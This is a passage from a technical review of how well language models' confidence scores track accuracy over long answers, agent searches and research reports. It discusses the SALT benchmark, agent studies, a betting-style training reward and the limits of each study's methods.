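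The 55 models tested included 15 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some results were surprisingly poor, such as an average of 37.8% of units correct on the DNA task, which requires only four fixed substitutions. The models' accuracy rankings agreed fairly well with their rankings on three established tests (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.85), so the tasks seem to measure something general even though they are artificial.

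### How errors spread along an answer

Models were right more often near the start of an answer than near the end. When 15% of the earlier units were wrong, the next unit was right only about half the time. That alone doesn't show that errors cause more errors, since a hard question would produce errors throughout. Amit and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on the DNA task, where the correct value of each unit depends on the input, not on what the model has already written.

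1. Take a model's own answer and pick a position in it.
2. Change some of the earlier units, either replacing wrong ones with right ones or right ones with random wrong ones.
3. Have the model write the unit at the chosen position again, and compare the result with what it writes after its original text.

Across 51,260 such trials, corrections raised the chance that the next unit was right by 12 percentage points on average, and corruptions lowered it by 23. The share of right units in the whole preceding text mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten. Since a wrong unit implies nothing false about the next one in this task, the harm must come from how the model continues a flawed text, perhaps by losing its place. The effect could be larger in prose, where errors can also spread through their content, as when a wrong profession in a biography leads to an invented career.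 Or it could be smaller, because a model writing prose can change the subject, which it can't do partway through a DNA sequence.

The researchers also estimated the effect of length, but only by regression because they didn't vary length at random. The chance that a unit was correct fell by about 43 percentage points as the answer grew, and 95% of that drop came within the first 67 units. The researchers conclude that earlier errors drive later accuracy and that length has a limited additional effect.

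Their own curves make length look just as important. At the start of an answer, the predicted chance that the next unit is right is 0.92 if everything before it is right and 0.25 if everything before it is wrong. At the longest length, the chance is about 0.23 even if everything before it is right. If a unit is a single letter, guessing among the four letters would do about as well, so the drop may level off only because accuracy can't fall much further. These are predictions from a fitted curve, and long flawless answers are probably rare in the data.

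### Confidence that doesn't fall with accuracy

Falling accuracy wouldn't hurt calibration if confidence fell by the same amount. It didn't in SALT. When Amit and colleagues used the average token probability as the confidence, ECE rose from about 20 points near the start of answers to more than 50 near the end. (*Atomic Calibration* found that confidence also changes with position in biographies.)

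Recalibrating by bins reversed the pattern, so ECE started high and then fell rapidly. This is probably because the recalibration fitted one correction to whole answers. Suppose a model gives 0.95 to every claim, and 90% of the claims in the first half of its answers are right but only 50% in the second half. The correction turns 0.95 into 0.70. Overall ECE is then 0, but confidence is 20 points too low in the first half and 20 points too high in the second. Computing ECE separately for early and late claims could reveal this problem.

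Strict matching by position exaggerates the decline. In an example from SALT's instructions, the correct list of colours is red, blue, red, green. A model that misses the first one and writes blue, red, green gets nothing right, although all three colours are in the passage and in the right order. Its token probabilities may well be high, since each colour follows the previous one in the passage. A single omission can therefore make everything after it count as a confident error. Accuracy rose when the scoring allowed for skipped units, most noticeably on the logic task. SALT still uses strict matching for its main results because a number in the wrong row of a matrix is wrong. The order of facts in a biography rarely matters, so a grader would not penalise a shift in position. Omissions can't explain the effect of the random corruptions, though, because these leave every unit in its place.

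### Which scores worked, and on what units

On average, token probabilities were better at ranking whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, by correctness than at ranking single units. The gap was small on the DNA task and large on word collection. The confidence scores of right and wrong single units overlapped heavily, which fits the near-chance ranking within answers described in the first section. A tool built on these scores might be able to show a user which row to check but not which entry.

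Results may differ for prose. Bouchard and colleagues generally got better results from claims than from whole sentences, but they measured confidence mostly by comparing sampled answers, a method Amit and colleagues did not test.

Scores computed from token probabilities beat both P(True) and stated confidence on calibration and ranking. The product of a unit's token probabilities ranked units best, and several token measures were almost equally good for calibration. This result probably depends on the tasks. A matrix entry has no synonyms, so a low probability can only reflect doubt about the value, whereas in a biography it can also reflect doubt about the wording. Stated confidence may also have done worse because the model had to judge all the units of an answer in a single prompt.

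The ECEs in SALT also don't describe the confidence a user would see. Many of the token measures don't run from 0 to 1, so the researchers rescaled them with settings fitted separately for each model, task and prompt style, then reported the best-performing combination for each metric. The ranking of the confidence measures carried over only partly to other tests. With lines as the unit, its rank correlation with the ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. Agreement with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, was weak.

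### Reasoning improves accuracy and worsens ranking

Amit and colleagues compared ordinary models with reasoning models of the same design and size. They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work step by step. The paper's main text and an appendix give very different figures. The table shows changes relative to the ordinary model.

| Comparison | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
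| Reasoning, main text | 78.2% higher | 60.8% lower | 23.3% lower |
| Reasoning model, appendix | about 78% higher | about 16% lower | about 5% lower |
| Reasoning model with step-by-step prompt, appendix | about 78% higher | about 21% lower | about 12% lower |

The direction is the same in every row, but the size of the effect differs enough to matter. The main text's figure would lower an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.58, which would make the scores nearly useless. The appendix's figure for reasoning models alone would lower it to 0.71, a drop many users wouldn't notice.

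The researchers measured confidence using only the tokens of the final answer, which may explain part of the loss in ranking. A reasoning model has often already worked out each entry and is copying it, so the probability is high whether the entry is right or wrong. Any doubt would show up earlier, in the reasoning. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Wang, Luo and colleagues also saw AUROC fall and ECE improve during reinforcement learning when they measured the confidence that models stated in their answers.

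The reasoning models seem to be better calibrated only because they are right more often. In a statistical analysis, their expected calibration error (ECE) was about 8 points lower overall. With accuracy held constant, it was half a point higher, with a confidence interval from 2.6 points lower to 4.9 points higher.

Amit and colleagues found that higher accuracy went with lower ECE among models that got fewer than 60% of units right, but with higher ECE among the 16 models above 60%. They conclude that higher accuracy causes higher ECE in the upper range, although their tests of the causal direction were ambiguous there, probably because of the small sample. However, one of their rescaling methods would produce the same pattern. It standardises a model's scores and passes them through the logistic function, which puts the average confidence near 0.5 however accurate the model is. A model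 that is right half the time then looks well calibrated, while one that is right 90% of the time has an ECE of about 40 points or more. Amit and colleagues say they used the best rescaling for each metric, which was binning for ECE, but binning replaces each score with an observed accuracy, so it shouldn't produce this pattern.

If the pattern comes from the rescaling, a rise in accuracy from 30% to 50% could cut ECE by 20 points without the model evaluating its answers any better. This problem doesn't affect the finding that reasoning worsens ranking, because the rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores.

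### Confidence during long agent tasks

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine. Its final answer may be short, but it depends on a long record of the model's earlier work, as the end of a long answer does. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's confidence along the way predicts whether it will succeed. Five open-weight models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters answered 646 hard questions eight times each, with up to 80 searches and page visits per attempt. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step.

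| | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 77% | 65% |
| Success rate | 31% | 31% |
| ECE (points) | 46 | 34 |
| AUROC | at most 0.60 | 0.85 |

At both stages, the ECE equals the gap between mean confidence and the success rate, so the agents were either overconfident or accurate in every confidence bin.

But the halfway gap is probably not a fair comparison, because the main prompt asked how likely the current step was to turn up useful information, not how likely the agent was to answer correctly. An agent can have a 77% chance of finding something relevant in a search and only a 31% chance of answering correctly. The final figure has the same problem unless the last score was about the answer itself.

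The finding that the ranking is weak halfway through is better established. On one of the models, Li and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked for the probability that the current path would lead to the correct answer. The ranking was again weak until close to the end. Combining several confidence measures didn't help either.

One explanation for the weakness is path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and starts another. In one example, the agent had to identify a person who was headmaster of a school from the 1940s to the 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Over the first four searches, its confidence fell from 70 to 55 as it tried the clues separately and then together. It then opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer, and its confidence rose to 85. A rule that stopped the agent when confidence fell below 60 would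 have ended the search one step before it found him.

On BrowseComp, the benchmark that example comes from, 87% of attempts contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5. Confidence had almost no correlation with success just before the last switch, but five steps after it the correlation was 0.3 to 0.5. Some of this increase may come from those steps being closer to the end of the attempt. Coding tasks give some independent evidence that switching matters. Agents switched only 2.1 times on average in these tasks, where they change files as they work and so find it harder to start again. Halfway through, AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested.

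Li and colleagues advise waiting until the end of an attempt and restarting if the final confidence is low. With a similar number of steps, this gave higher accuracy than interrupting the agent to make it reconsider. Of the attempts that ended with confidence below 80, 95% had failed. Of those with confidence below 80 halfway through, 68% failed, compared with 62% of all attempts. A second model that read the record of the work and looked for signs such as repeated failed searches predicted failure better at the halfway point, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. They tried this with only one agent on one benchmark.

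### Training agents to state better confidence

*DualStake* (Xu, Liang et al., 2026) studied smaller agents that search Wikipedia before answering short questions. After ordinary reinforcement learning for accuracy, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B was right 37% of the time and had an average ECE of 52 points. The paper also compared confidence scores given after the last search but before the answer with scores given after the answer. The earlier score had the lower ECE in all four models tested, but not always the higher AUROC. Experiments on the model's activations suggested that the later score mostly follows the earlier one.

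They then trained both scores with a reward that works like a bet. A right answer earns the confidence $c$, and a wrong one loses it. If the answer has probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$qc - (1-q)c = (2q-1)\,c.$$

Unlike the Brier reward, this reward is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer is 60% likely to be right, the expected reward is $0.2c$, so the model should claim as much confidence as it can. If the answer is 40% likely to be right, the model should claim as little as possible. The researchers reduce this effect by treating scores above 0.9 as 0.9 and scores below 0.1 as 0.1, but the model still has no incentive to say 0.6.

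In their tests, the method lowered average ECE to 18 points and raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.71, with no loss of accuracy. A Brier-based reward did nearly as well, at 19 points and 0.68. Temperature scaling reached the lowest ECE, 15 points, but its AUROC was only 0.54.

### Research reports without a reference answer

Agents also write research reports, which combine the difficulties of long tasks and long answers and usually have no reference to grade against. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a three-stage system that attaches confidence to claims during the research.

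1. A planner divides the topic into sections.
2. A researcher turns each section into smaller questions. It thinks, searches and reads in a loop, and gives a new confidence score as evidence comes in.
3. A writer combines the findings into a report.

They describe the score as a measure of how well the evidence read so far supports the current conclusion, not as the probability that the final answer is correct. A score of 8 out of 10 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of such claims are true.

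In one published example, an agent's confidence score rose even though the agent had learned nothing new. It was researching the investment principles of the Chinese businessman Duan Yongping. The first search returned a one-sentence summary of three principles, among results that mostly agreed with it, and the agent's confidence was 3. The agent then opened the document behind the summary, which contained only the same sentence, and its confidence rose to 8. Reading the document may have looked like checking the summary.

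Yuan and colleagues measured calibration only on xBench-DeepSearch, a set of research questions. Their system had an ECE of 34 points, against 36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 39 for GPT-4o. The lead is small and the error is large, though they call it notably low. They graded the reports on coverage, insight, following instructions and readability, none of which depends on the confidence scores. They observe that the system gives higher confidence to statistics and scientific facts than to claims about philosophy or policy. That is sensible, but a system that was overconfident about everything could show the same pattern. They report a significant increase in users' trust, but their main experiments don't measure trust.

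Evaluators could test calibration directly by sampling a few hundred claims from finished reports, checking them by hand against sources, and comparing the verdicts with the scores. They would have to sample from the final text, because one score for a small research question may cover several claims once the writer turns the findings into prose.

### How recent the tested models are

SALT includes no Claude models, and its newest closed models are GPT-5.1 and preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Li and colleagues used only open-weight models because they needed token probabilities. Several studies in earlier sections tested newer closed models, but mostly on short answers. For example, they tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on factual questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on trivia. Developers' reports may not fill this gap, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration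 figures in the reports for nine recent models.

The agent study, which included Kimi K2.6 and two Qwen3.5 models, has the best evidence here on 2026 models doing long work. Kimi K2.6 was the largest of the five models and the most successful, with a 62% success rate. Halfway through, its confidence predicted success better than the other models' did (AUROC 0.67), but at the end it was slightly worse (0.82, compared with 0.85 to 0.88). Five models are too few to show a trend, but these results give no sign that confidence becomes more informative as agents become more capable.
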